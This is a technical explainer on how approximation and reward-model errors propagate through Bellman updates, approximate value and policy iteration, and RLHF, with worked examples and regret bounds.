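# How approximation errors propagate through approximate dynamic programming and reinforcement learning from learned rewards

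## What are Bellman updates and learned rewards, and where do errors enter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose a sequence of actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. Engineers use it to control robots, play games and fine-tune large language models. Most of its methods estimate how much reward will follow from taking a given action now and acting sensibly afterwards. Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, computes this quantity exactly when the problem is small and fully known. Approximate dynamic programming estimates it for larger problems, usually by fitting a neural network to data. The estimates contain errors, and because each round of the calculation starts from the previous round's result, an early error can grow or shrink and still affect the final behaviour. In language-model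 training the reward is also an estimate, which adds a second source of error.

### A machine with three states

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Take a factory machine that is good, worn or broken, and an operator who at each step either runs it or repairs it. Running a good machine earns 1 and leaves it worn. Running a worn machine also earns 1, but breaks it. Repair earns nothing and returns a good or worn machine to good condition. A broken machine earns nothing and stays broken whatever the operator does. (The transitions here are certain, to keep the arithmetic short; in general they are random.)

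A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. Its value function V gives the expected sum of future rewards from each starting state, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. Its action-value function Q gives this sum for each state and first action, with the policy choosing every later action. With γ = 0.9, the policy "always run" has value 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 from a good machine and 1 from a worn one. The policy "run when good, repair when worn" earns 1 every second step forever, so its value is 5.26 from a good machine and 4.74 from a worn one. This policy is optimal. A policy's regret is the optimal value minus its own value, so "always run" has a regret of 5.26 − 1.9 = 3.36 when the machine starts out good.

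The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. It is 10 here and would be 100 at γ = 0.99. It is also the largest value any policy can have when each reward lies between 0 and 1 (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

### Bellman updates

A Bellman update replaces an estimate of value by the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Using an estimate inside its own training target in this way is called bootstrapping. There are two versions. One evaluates a fixed policy π, and the other assumes the best available action at the next step:

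(T^π Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ chosen by π

(T Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E the average over where the transition may lead. T^π is the Bellman operator of the policy, and T the Bellman optimality operator. Applying T twice to the machine, from estimates of zero, gives these numbers:

| State and action | Start | After one update | After two updates | Optimal Q |
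| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, run | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 5.26 |
| Good, repair | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.74 |
| Worn, run | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worn, repair | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.74 |
| Broken, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate in every state. After two updates it still runs a worn machine, because the estimate is 1 for running it and 0.9 for repairing it. A third update raises "worn, repair" to 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 and the greedy policy becomes optimal, although the estimates are still far too low. The policy depends only on the order of the estimates within each state, so even large errors are harmless if they preserve that order, but a small error that changes it can make the policy worse.

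Repeated updates converge because each one shrinks the differences between estimates. For any two estimates Q₁ and Q₂, the maximum norm ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖∞ is the largest gap between them over all states and actions. Applying T^π to both cancels the identical rewards and leaves γ times an average of gaps at the next step. That average cannot exceed the largest gap, so the new largest gap is at most γ times the old one. The same bound holds for T, which takes a maximum over next actions. If a is the best next action under Q₁, the maximum of Q₂ is at least Q₂(s′, a), so the maximum of Q₁ exceeds the maximum of Q₂ by at most Q₁(s′, a) − Q₂(s′, a), which is no more than the largest gap. Swapping Q₁ and Q₂ gives the other direction. Both operators are therefore contractions with factor γ.

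Value iteration applies T repeatedly. The optimal Q is the only function that T leaves unchanged, so after k rounds the distance to it is at most γ^k times the initial distance d. Chen and colleagues use this to show that value iteration needs at most log(d/ε)/(1−γ) rounds to come within ε of the optimal Q. For the machine, 63 rounds are enough to come within 0.01.

Policy iteration computes the action values of the current policy, switches to the greedy policy for those values, and repeats. Under the policy "always run", a worn machine has action values of 1 for running and 1.71 for repair, so the first switch yields the optimal policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes policy iteration as Newton's method applied to the Bellman equation. With exact values, no switch can make the policy worse. Ghavamzadeh, in *Finite-Sample Analysis in Reinforcement Learning*,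 questions whether this holds when the values are approximate.

Policy-gradient methods skip the greedy switch and adjust the policy's own parameters in small steps. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the direction of the step as

gradient of V = 1/(1−γ) · E[∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a)]

where the average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits, and the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the amount by which an action beats the policy's usual behaviour. Under "always run", repairing a worn machine has an advantage of 0.71, so from a policy close to that one a gradient step makes repair more likely. Chi and colleagues assume exact values and gradients in their analysis. In practice a learned value function, the critic, often supplies the advantages, and then its errors enter the direction of every step.

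### Rewards learned from comparisons

The rewards in the machine example were given. Chen and colleagues likewise assume for most of their results that the learner knows the reward function, though they add that one can often relax this assumption. Nobody can write down a reward function for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models fit one to human judgements. In the usual pipeline, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between responses, fit a reward model to those preferences, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT inherited, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the optimisation.

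The fitting usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Given a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its last internal state into a single number.

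The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no probability, so the data cannot determine the scores' absolute level. This doesn't affect choices among responses to the same prompt, but responses to different prompts with the same score need not be equally good. The formula also assumes that each response has a single underlying strength, which human choices reflect with some noise. If people on balance prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well.

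In the last step the developer maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is normally the instruction-tuned model that the optimisation starts from:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which Chen and colleagues give:

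π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy is indifferent between two responses and the reward model puts one of them ahead by 1. At β = 1 the optimised policy picks the favourite 73% of the time, and at β = 0.2 over 99% of the time. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, so developers approach the solution by other means, policy gradients among them.

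Lambert also lists how this set-up differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. A prompt and its complete response usually make up a whole episode, the response does not determine the next prompt, the reward arrives once, and there is no discounting. In this view, there is no next state to bootstrap from, so repeated Bellman updates mostly do not apply until someone assigns values to partial responses.

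### Where the errors come from

Fitting a network to data introduces three kinds of error. Approximation error arises when the function class is too small for any setting of the weights to reproduce the target. Statistical error arises because the data are finite, so a network that fits the sample well may do worse on other data. Optimisation error arises when training stops short of the best fit to the sample. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* that the trained network's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most the approximation error, plus the optimisation error, plus twice the largest gap between sample loss and expected loss over the function class. The gap counts twice because the sample loss can be too low for the trained network and too high for the better network it is compared with.

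Approximate value iteration poses a fitting problem of this sort in every round. The common version, fitted Q-iteration, draws a batch of observed transitions, computes for each the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) from the current estimate, and fits the next estimate to those targets by regression. Write the result as

Q_{k+1} = T Q_k + ε_k

so that ε_k is the error of round k. For estimates built as weighted sums of d fixed features, Ghavamzadeh bounds the size of ε_k by four times the error of the best available fit, plus terms that shrink roughly as √(d/N) with N samples. Four times the data would about halve those terms and leave the first untouched. More features tend to reduce the first and enlarge the rest.

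Bootstrapping can introduce a bias that ordinary regression lacks. One way to evaluate a policy is to look for an estimate with a small Bellman residual, the difference between the estimate and its own Bellman update. Jiao and colleagues show that when only one next state is observed per transition, the expected squared gap between estimate and target equals the squared residual plus the variance of the target. That variance depends on the estimate, because the estimate is part of the target. Minimising the gap can therefore favour an estimate with a larger residual but a less noisy target, and more data does not remove this bias. They describe a remedy that trains a second network on the same targets and subtracts its loss to cancel the variance.

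Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, separated some of these sources of error experimentally. They ran fitted Q-iteration on eight problems small enough to solve exactly, computing every target without sampling so that only the network's limits could introduce error. They then compared the resulting solution with the network's best direct fit to the optimal Q. With small networks, the solution was much worse than the best fit, which means that repeated fitting had added an error of its own. Function approximation was not a major problem with large networks. When sampling was restored, the networks overfit, and stopping each fit at the right moment improved the results.

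Choosing an action can also introduce error. When actions are continuous, a program cannot try them all, so a second network often searches for the best one. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) therefore bounds the error in updating the critic separately from the error in improving the policy.

A wrong reward behaves differently from all of these errors, as the machine example shows. Suppose that in one round the fit overstates the value of a broken machine by 0.5, and that every later round is exact. The overstatement falls to 0.45, then 0.41, and is 0.06 after twenty rounds. Now suppose that every fit is exact, but a learned reward gives a broken machine 0.5 per step when the true reward is 0. The machine's estimated value is 0.5 after the first update and 0.95 after the second, and it climbs towards 5. Running a worn machine then seems to be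 worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, compared with about 5.4 for repairing it, so exact value iteration converges to the policy that breaks the machine.

If the fitting error ε_k were the same in every round, it would act like an error in the reward, because the iteration would be identical to an exact one with reward r + ε. But new fitting errors arise in each round, and they may partly cancel. More data, a larger network or longer training can also reduce them, although the effect of the remaining error on the policy can grow with the effective horizon. Applying these remedies to the values does not correct a wrong reward. The Bellman residual doesn't show that the reward is wrong either, because it can be zero when computed with the learned reward.

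A reward model is itself a fitted function, so it has approximation, statistical and optimisation errors, as well as any error from the Bradley–Terry assumption. In the standard pipeline, these errors stay fixed once the developer stops training the reward model, and optimisation then tends to shift the policy towards responses that the model scores too highly. Chen and colleagues also describe an online variant that updates the reward model at each iteration with new comparisons between the current policy's responses, so the reward error can change during the run.

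### Two ways to measure an error

The contraction argument measures error in the maximum norm, which is the largest error over all states and actions. Regression does not control this norm, because it minimises an average over the data, the weighted norm ‖f‖_μ = √(E_μ[f²]), where μ is the distribution of states and actions in the training set. Suppose the machine was good in 50% of the recorded steps, worn in 49% and broken in 1%, and that an estimate is exact except that it overstates the value of a broken machine by 5. Its error is 5 in the maximum norm and √(0.01 × 25) = 0.5 in the weighted norm.

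This mismatch breaks the convergence proof. The Bellman update shrinks gaps in the maximum norm, but the regression that follows is a projection in the weighted norm and can widen the largest gap again. Fu and colleagues note that the two steps together need not be a contraction in any norm. Fitting in the maximum norm would preserve the proof, but Ghavamzadeh explains that people rarely do it because it takes a lot of computation when there are many states. Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos (2010) instead bounded the final policy's loss directly in terms of the average errors in each round. Their bound includes a factor for the difference between the training data and the states that matter to the policy.

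## How do errors in value estimates reach the policy?

Value estimates affect behaviour only through the actions they favour. In the simplest case, a learner finishes estimating and then always acts greedily on its estimates. Approximate dynamic programming takes such a greedy step in every round and adds a new error each time, so the analysis of many rounds builds on the loss from one step.

### One greedy step

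Let V̂ be an estimate that lies within ε of the optimal value V* in every state. The greedy policy π looks one step ahead and takes the action with the largest r(s, a) + γ · E[V̂(s′)]. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, asked whether small errors in V̂ could make this policy arbitrarily bad, and proved that they cannot. From every starting state,

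V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)

The proof uses the state z where the regret is largest. Let L be that regret, a an optimal action in z, and b the action that π takes there. Write E_a and E_b for averages over the states that a and b lead to.

1. The policy took b, so b looks at least as good as a under the estimate: r(z, a) + γE_a[V̂] ≤ r(z, b) + γE_b[V̂].
2. The estimate can be too low by ε on the left and too high by ε on the right. Putting V* in its place therefore gives r(z, a) + γE_a[V*] ≤ r(z, b) + γE_b[V*] + 2γε. The left side is now V*(z), because a is optimal.
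3. The policy's true value is V^π(z) = r(z, b) + γE_b[V^π]. Subtracting this from both sides leaves L ≤ 2γε + γE_b[V* − V^π].
4. No state has a regret above L, so the average on the right is at most L. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2γε/(1−γ).

The factor of 2 appears because the estimate can be too low for the good action and too high for the bad one at the same time. The γ appears because the errors are in the values of states one step away. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears because the policy may make a mistake of this size at every step. Singh and Yee describe the worst case as a policy that loses about twice the approximation error per step.

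The learner may instead estimate action values, with Q̂ within ε of Q* everywhere. Q̂(z, a) ≤ Q̂(z, b) by the choice of b, so Q*(z, a) exceeds Q*(z, b) by at most 2ε. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives a bound of 2ε/(1−γ). The numerator has no factor γ because the errors now affect the comparison between actions directly.

The three-state machine from the previous section can reach this bound. With γ = 0.9, a good machine has optimal action values of 5.26 for running it and 4.74 for repairing it. Suppose the estimates put both at 5.00, an error of 0.263 each, and the greedy policy breaks the tie in favour of repair. Repairing a good machine earns nothing and leaves it good, so the policy repairs it at every step and never earns anything. Its regret is therefore 5.26, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.263/0.1.

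A mistake on the worn machine has a different effect. Running it gives up 3.74 compared with repair, and only an error of 1.87 or more can make the policy do it. The bound for that error is 37.4, ten times the true regret of 3.74. The machine breaks straight away, so the operator cannot repeat the mistake. Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, derives an exact formula that covers both cases:

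V*(s) − V^π(s) = E[ Σ γ^t · (V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, π(s_t))) ]

The sum is over the states s_t that the greedy policy visits, and each term is the optimal value lost by taking the policy's action in that state. On the good machine, the term is 0.526 at every step, which adds up to 5.26. On the worn machine, it is 3.74 once and then 0.

Both bounds assume that the policy finds the best action under its own estimate, but with continuous actions it may only come close. *Upper bounds on policy loss* shows that if the chosen action's estimated value is up to η below the highest, the regret can grow by a further η/(1−γ). The reason is again that the shortfall can recur at every step.

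### A bound that one can compute

Nobody can look up ε in practice, because it depends on the unknown V*. Singh and Yee, who credit this objection to Williams and Baird, answer it with the Bellman residual. Let δ be the largest size of the residual TV̂ − V̂ in any state. Since T leaves V* unchanged and shrinks gaps by γ,

‖V* − V̂‖∞ ≤ ‖TV* − TV̂‖∞ + ‖TV̂ − V̂‖∞ ≤ γ‖V* − V̂‖∞ + δ

so ε is at most δ/(1−γ). Substituting this into the theorem bounds the regret by 2γδ/(1−γ)².

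This bound is looser than necessary. Singh and Yee credit tighter bounds of the same type to Williams and Baird, who published *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* in 1994. A short argument removes one factor of 1/(1−γ). The updated estimate TV̂ lies within γδ/(1−γ) of V*, because T is a contraction. It lies within the same distance of V^π, because π is greedy for V̂ and so T^πV̂ = TV̂. The regret is at most the sum of the two distances, 2γδ/(1−γ).

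A small residual guarantees a good policy, but a policy can also be good when the residual is large, as the machine example shows. After two exact rounds of value iteration from zero, the values are 1.9 for a good machine, 1 for a worn one and 0 for a broken one. A further update raises the worn machine's value to 1.71 and changes nothing else, so the residual δ is 0.71. The looser bound on the policy's loss is then 128 and the tighter one is 12.8, although no policy on this machine can lose more than 5.26. The greedy policy for these values, which looks one step ahead, is already optimal.

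Singh and Yee's theorem applies once a learner has a good approximation, but it does not guarantee that a learning method will find one. They also warn that a policy can lose little discounted reward and still fail completely. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, then at γ = 0.9 the goal is worth only 0.005 from the start, and a policy that never reaches it has a regret of just that amount.

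### Errors that cost nothing

The bounds grow in proportion to ε, but the true regret changes in jumps. In a state with two actions, the action gap is the difference between their optimal values. If each estimate is off by less than half the gap, the better action still has the higher estimate, so the greedy policy takes it. In the machine example, the gap is 0.53 when the machine is good and 3.74 when it is worn. Errors in Q below 0.263 therefore cause no regret, but an error just above that can cause a regret of 5.26. When V̂ supplies the values, its errors are multiplied by γ before the actions are compared, so an error somewhat above half the gap may still be harmless.

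Farahmand used this to explain why a policy can be close to optimal while its value estimates are still far off, as practitioners had often noticed. He ran value iteration for a random walk on a 500-state chain with γ = 0.95. The largest error in the action values fell roughly as γ^k over k rounds, as the contraction argument predicts. The average regret fell faster, at about γ^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds reduce the error to 8% of its initial size and the regret to less than 1%.

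His theorem links the speed to how common small gaps are. Suppose that, among the states the optimal policy visits, the share with a gap between 0 and t is at most c · t^ζ for constants c and ζ. With an error of ε, the greedy policy can choose a suboptimal action only where the gap is at most 2ε, and it loses at most 2ε each time. The average loss per decision is therefore at most 2ε · c(2ε)^ζ, which is proportional to ε^(1+ζ). If ζ = 1, halving the error quarters the loss. If ζ = 0, the condition doesn't limit the number of small gaps, and the loss is again proportional to ε. Farahmand multiplies the loss per decision by a coverage coefficient to get the total regret, because the greedy policy may visit different states from the optimal policy.

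The protection the gap gives depends on the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a good machine is worth 50.3, ten times as much as at γ = 0.9, but the gap between running and repairing it is still about 0.5. This is because repairing a good machine once only delays its earnings by a step. The estimates must therefore be accurate to about half a percent of the value, whereas 5% was enough at γ = 0.9. A controller that acts many times a second also tends to face small gaps, because a single action changes little.

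### Repeating the update

Written for state values, a round of approximate value iteration is

V_{k+1} = T V_k + ε_k

The contraction shrinks the distance to V* by the factor γ, and the new error adds at most its own size. So

‖V* − V_{k+1}‖∞ ≤ γ‖V* − V_k‖∞ + ‖ε_k‖∞

Applying the same inequality to V_k, then to V_{k−1}, and so on back to the start gives, after K rounds,

‖V* − V_K‖∞ ≤ γ^K ‖V* − V_0‖∞ + ‖ε_{K−1}‖∞ + γ‖ε_{K−2}‖∞ + γ²‖ε_{K−3}‖∞ + …

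An error made k rounds ago is weighted by γ^k. At γ = 0.9, an error from ten rounds ago counts for 35% of its original size, and at γ = 0.99 it takes about a hundred rounds to shrink that much. Early errors therefore matter little in a run with many rounds, and extra data or longer fitting helps most in the last rounds. If the errors themselves shrink to zero, so does the distance to V*.

If no error ever exceeds ε, the weights sum to at most 1/(1−γ), and in the limit the estimate lies within ε/(1−γ) of V*. The learner then takes a greedy step on this estimate. Putting ε/(1−γ) into Singh and Yee's theorem in place of ε gives the classical bound for repeated updates:

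regret ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)²

One factor of 1/(1−γ) accounts for how errors from successive rounds accumulate in the estimate, and the other for how often the final policy can repeat a mistake as it acts. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, attribute the bound to several earlier works, including Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's 1996 textbook *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, which also covers approximate policy iteration.

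The second factor makes a large difference when the horizon is long. The table is for rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, where ε is the total error in V̂ in the third column and the error that each round adds in the fourth.

| γ | Largest possible value | Bound for one greedy step | Bound for repeated updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.98 | 198 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19.98 | 19,980 |

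At γ = 0.99, the loss from one greedy step is at most 1.98, which is a useful guarantee because a policy can lose as much as 100. The bound for repeated updates is 198, which exceeds that maximum and so guarantees nothing. To guarantee a regret of at most 1 with the repeated-update bound, a learner would have to keep the error below 0.00005 in every state and every round.

### Policies that get worse or go round in circles

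Approximate policy iteration estimates each policy's value from scratch, so the new estimate does not include errors from earlier rounds. This makes it less obvious why the bound contains the factor 1/(1−γ) twice. Let V̂ be an estimate within ε of the current policy's value V^π, and let π′ be the greedy policy for V̂.

π′ can now be worse than π, which is impossible with exact values. In each state, the action π′ chooses looks at least as good under V̂ as the one π would choose. By the argument in steps 1 and 2 above, taking that action once and then following π is therefore worse than following π throughout by at most 2γε. But π′ can lose that much at every step, so its value can be lower than that of π by up to 2γε/(1−γ).

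Now compare π′ with the optimal policy. If V̂ were exact and no switch made anything worse, each round would shrink the largest regret by the factor γ. The error adds up to 2γε because π′ may prefer a wrong action to the optimal one. It adds up to γ · 2γε/(1−γ) more because, from the next step on, π′ may be worse than the policy that the learner evaluated. These two terms sum to 2γε/(1−γ), so

new regret ≤ γ · old regret + 2γε/(1−γ)

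The loss that each switch can cause accumulates over many rounds, which multiplies the last term by 1/(1−γ) and again gives a limit of 2γε/(1−γ)².

If the policy stops changing, the bound on regret is smaller. Then π′ = π, so the new policy is no worse than the old one, and the inequality reduces to regret ≤ γ · regret + 2γε. The regret is therefore at most 2γε/(1−γ), the same bound as after a single greedy step. *Topics in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2021) also allows the greedy step to fall short by up to η, which makes the bound (η + 2γε)/(1−γ)² in general and (η + 2γε)/(1−γ) when the policy stops changing.

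However, the policy may never settle. Bertsekas (2011), in *Approximate policy iteration*, gives an example with two states. In state 1 the learner can stay or leave for state 2, and state 2 always leads back to state 1. Only staying earns anything. Suppose staying always succeeds and earns 1, γ = 0.9, and the learner must describe both values with one number w, giving state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. While the policy is to stay, all the data come from state 1, whose true value is 10. The fit therefore sets w = 10 and values state 2 at 20, although its true value is 9. Leaving now looks worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, against 10 for staying, so the learner switches to leaving. That policy earns nothing, so the next fit sets w = 0. Staying then looks worth 1, against 0 for leaving, so the learner switches back and the cycle repeats.

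Some versions of the method update the policy while changing w in small steps. In this example, w converges to 1.11, where the two actions tie. This matches neither policy's value in state 1, which is 10 for one and 0 for the other. Bertsekas therefore recommends using simulation to evaluate the policies produced along the way and choosing the best.

Bertsekas suspected that such oscillation also matters in practice, citing Tetris. Approximate policy iteration with 22 features of the board had reached average scores of a few thousand. A random search over the weights of the same features had reached 600,000 to 900,000, so the features could support a much better policy than the one policy iteration found. He left open whether oscillation was the cause or whether Tetris is hard for methods that work through value estimates. He also described how to prevent oscillation by dividing the states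 into fixed groups and giving all the states in a group the same value. The policies then converge and the smaller bound holds, but the method can represent fewer value functions.

### A chain on which the bound is exact

Scherrer and Lesner showed that a better analysis cannot remove the double factor from approximate value iteration, though many researchers regarded it as too pessimistic for real applications. They used a chain of states that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had devised to prove the same for policy iteration.

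The states have the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state 1 nothing happens and the reward is always 0. In every other state i the learner can move down to i − 1 for a reward of 0, or stay for a penalty:

r_i = −2ε(γ − γ^i)/(1−γ)

The optimal policy always moves, and V* is 0 everywhere. The iteration starts from V*. The first round makes an error of −ε in state 1 and +ε in state 2, the second round −ε in state 2 and +ε in state 3, and so on up the chain. All other errors are zero.

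With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, staying in state 2 gives a reward of −1.8. After the first round, the estimates are −1 for state 1, +1 for state 2 and 0 elsewhere. In state 2, moving therefore has an estimated value of 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and staying has an estimated value of −1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.9. The actions tie, so a greedy policy may stay. It then receives −1.8 at every step forever, a regret of 1.8/0.1 = 18.

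In the second round, the exact update gives state 2 a value of −0.9 and state 3 a value of +0.9, and the new errors push these to −1.9 and +1.9. Moving from state 3 looks worth 0.9 × (−1.9) = −1.71. Staying there costs 3.42, so it looks worth −3.42 + 0.9 × 1.9 = −1.71, which is another tie. The policy now moves correctly in state 2 but can stay in state 3, with a regret of 34.2. The pattern continues:

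| Round | State with the tie | Error in that state's estimate | Penalty for staying | Regret if the policy stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.9 | 3.42 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.71 | 4.88 | 48.8 |
| 10 | 11 | 6.51 | 11.7 | 117 |
| Limit | – | 10 | 18 | 180 |

With an error of ε = 1 per iteration and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the error in the value estimates grows as 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … towards ε/(1−γ) = 10. If the estimates can be wrong by 10 in either direction, the policy may choose an action that carries a penalty of up to 2 × 0.9 × 10 = 18. Incurring that penalty at every step forever gives a total discounted loss of 18/(1−0.9) = 180, which equals the bound of 2γε/(1−γ)².

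Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues (2012), in *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration*, split the regret into two parts, which makes the source of this number clearer. The first is the distance from the optimal value to the updated estimate, before the round's new error, and the second is the difference between that estimate and what the policy actually earns. In the limit of the chain, the optimal value is 0, the updated estimate is −9 and the policy earns −180, so the first part contributes only 9 of the 180 and the second contributes 171. The second part is large because the estimate counts one penalty followed by a high-valued state, while the policy keeps incurring the penalty.

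The Bellman residual would reveal the problem here. In the limit, the state with the tie has an estimate of +10 and an updated value of −9, so its residual is 19, even though the error in each round is at most 1. A learner that could compute exact updates in every state would detect this, but one that fits sampled data usually can't check every state.

The chain also shows that almost all the possible reward can be lost when γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the case where the bound of 198 exceeded the largest possible loss. If the chain ends at state 70 and every reward is raised by 1, all values rise by 100 and the comparisons between actions stay the same. Staying in state 70 then earns 0.01 per step, while moving earns 1. Even when the iteration starts with the correct values, 69 rounds with an error of at most 0.01 each can produce a greedy policy that stays in state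 70 forever and collects 1 out of a possible 100.

This takes a very unlucky combination of conditions. The errors have to move up the chain in step with the iteration, with opposite signs in neighbouring states, and the penalties have to match them. The policy must also break ties the wrong way, although with slightly smaller penalties this wouldn't be necessary. The regret also depends on the starting state, and is zero from state 1. When the action gaps are large or the errors partly cancel, the regret can be far below the bound.

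### Cycling through past policies

Since the bound is exact, a better guarantee requires a different algorithm. Scherrer and Lesner found one that leaves the training of approximate value iteration unchanged and alters only what the learner does with the result. Each round k has a greedy policy π_k. Instead of running the last one for ever, the learner keeps the last m of them. It takes its first action from the newest policy, the next from the one before, and so on back to the oldest, and then starts again from the newest. Such a policy is non-stationary, meaning that its action depends on the time as well as on the state. In the limit its regret is at most

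2γε/((1−γ)(1−γ^m))

With m = 1, this is the old bound. As m grows, 1 − γ^m approaches 1, so the bound approaches 2γε/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound falls from 198 with one policy to 20.7 with ten and 3.1 with a hundred.

This is because value iteration builds each estimate from the one before. The newest estimate is the reward for one action of the newest policy plus the discounted previous estimate, which was built in the same way from the previous policy, and so on back. Apart from the errors, the newest estimate is therefore the value of a plan that uses the newest policy for one step, then the previous policy for one step, and so on. Cycling carries out that plan, so if m is large, the estimate is within about ε/(1−γ) of what the learner actually earns. The iteration has never evaluated the plan of running the newest policy forever.

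After the first round on the chain, the newest policy stays in state 2 and the previous policy moves in every state. A learner that alternates between them incurs the penalty of 1.8 once, then moves to state 1 and incurs no further penalty. Its regret is 1.8 instead of 18. As the number of rounds grows, its regret approaches 18 instead of 180.

Two policies are enough on this chain, but not on every problem. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2018) changes the chain so that the bad action moves the learner up m − 1 states. The other policies in the cycle bring it back down by the time the newest policy acts again, and that policy repeats the mistake. The learner therefore incurs the penalty every m steps, and its regret equals the bound for that m. The result covers value iteration, policy iteration and the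 methods in between, which apply the current policy's Bellman update a fixed number of times per round.

A changing policy helps even though every discounted MDP has an optimal policy that never changes. Lesner and Scherrer explain this by comparison with a problem that ends after a fixed number of steps. In such a problem, the best action depends on how much time is left, and value iteration produces a separate policy for each number of steps remaining. With an error of ε per round, following those policies in order loses at most about 2ε/(1−γ) in value. Cutting off an endless problem after enough steps, on the order of the effective horizon times a logarithm, changes its values very little, so much the same guarantee applies.

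Practitioners rarely use such cycles, partly because of the memory they require. A cycle as long as the effective horizon lowers the bound to 3.164γε/(1−γ), but this means storing 100 policies at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. When each policy is a large neural network, that takes a lot of memory to guard against a worst case that may never occur. Policy iteration must also be changed to evaluate the whole cycle in each round instead of the latest policy. Scherrer and Lesner's simplest version, which cycles through every policy since the start, may get worse from one round to the next even without errors. Its guarantee also contains an extra term that, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, stays above 1 for more than 1,200 rounds. They therefore offer a second version with a fixed cycle length m, which avoids both problems but keeps the factor 1/(1−γ^m).

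## What if errors are small on average but large in some states?

The bounds in the previous section depend on the largest error in any state, which regression does not control. The average error does limit the largest error, but only loosely. If the data cover N states evenly, the largest error can be up to √N times the root-mean-square error. With a million states, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 guarantees only that no single error exceeds 10.

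*Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) illustrates the problem with a chain of N states. Moving left or right succeeds 90% of the time. The two end states, which the learner cannot leave, give a reward of 1 per step, and all other states give 0. The learner starts with value estimates of zero and fits a straight line to the values along the chain in every round. The first update gives values of 1 at the ends and 0 in between. The line with the smallest maximum error is 1/2 everywhere, and that error is 1/2 for any chain length. At γ = 0.9, the classical bound on regret is then 90, although no policy can have a discounted return above 10. The line with the smallest average error is 0 everywhere. It is wrong only in the two end states, so its average error is 2/N, or 0.0002 with 10,000 states.

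### From an average error to regret

To use the average error, we have to account for the difference between the states in the data and the states the policy visits. Let Q̂ be an estimate of Q*, π the greedy policy for Q̂, π* the optimal policy, and e(s, a) the size of Q̂'s error at state s and action a.

1. In state s, the estimates put π's action at least level with the optimal one. The optimal value that π gives up there is therefore at most e(s, π*(s)) + e(s, π(s)).
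2. By the exact formula in the previous section, known as the performance difference lemma, the regret is the discounted sum of these losses over the states that π visits. Weight a visit at step t by (1−γ)γ^t, so that the weights sum to 1. The regret is then 1/(1−γ) times the average loss over those visits.
3. Write ν for the distribution of these visits, paired with the action of either π or π*, and μ for the distribution of the data. Multiplying and dividing by μ gives E_ν[e²] = E_μ[(ν/μ) · e²] ≤ C · E_μ[e²], where C is the largest value of the ratio ν/μ.
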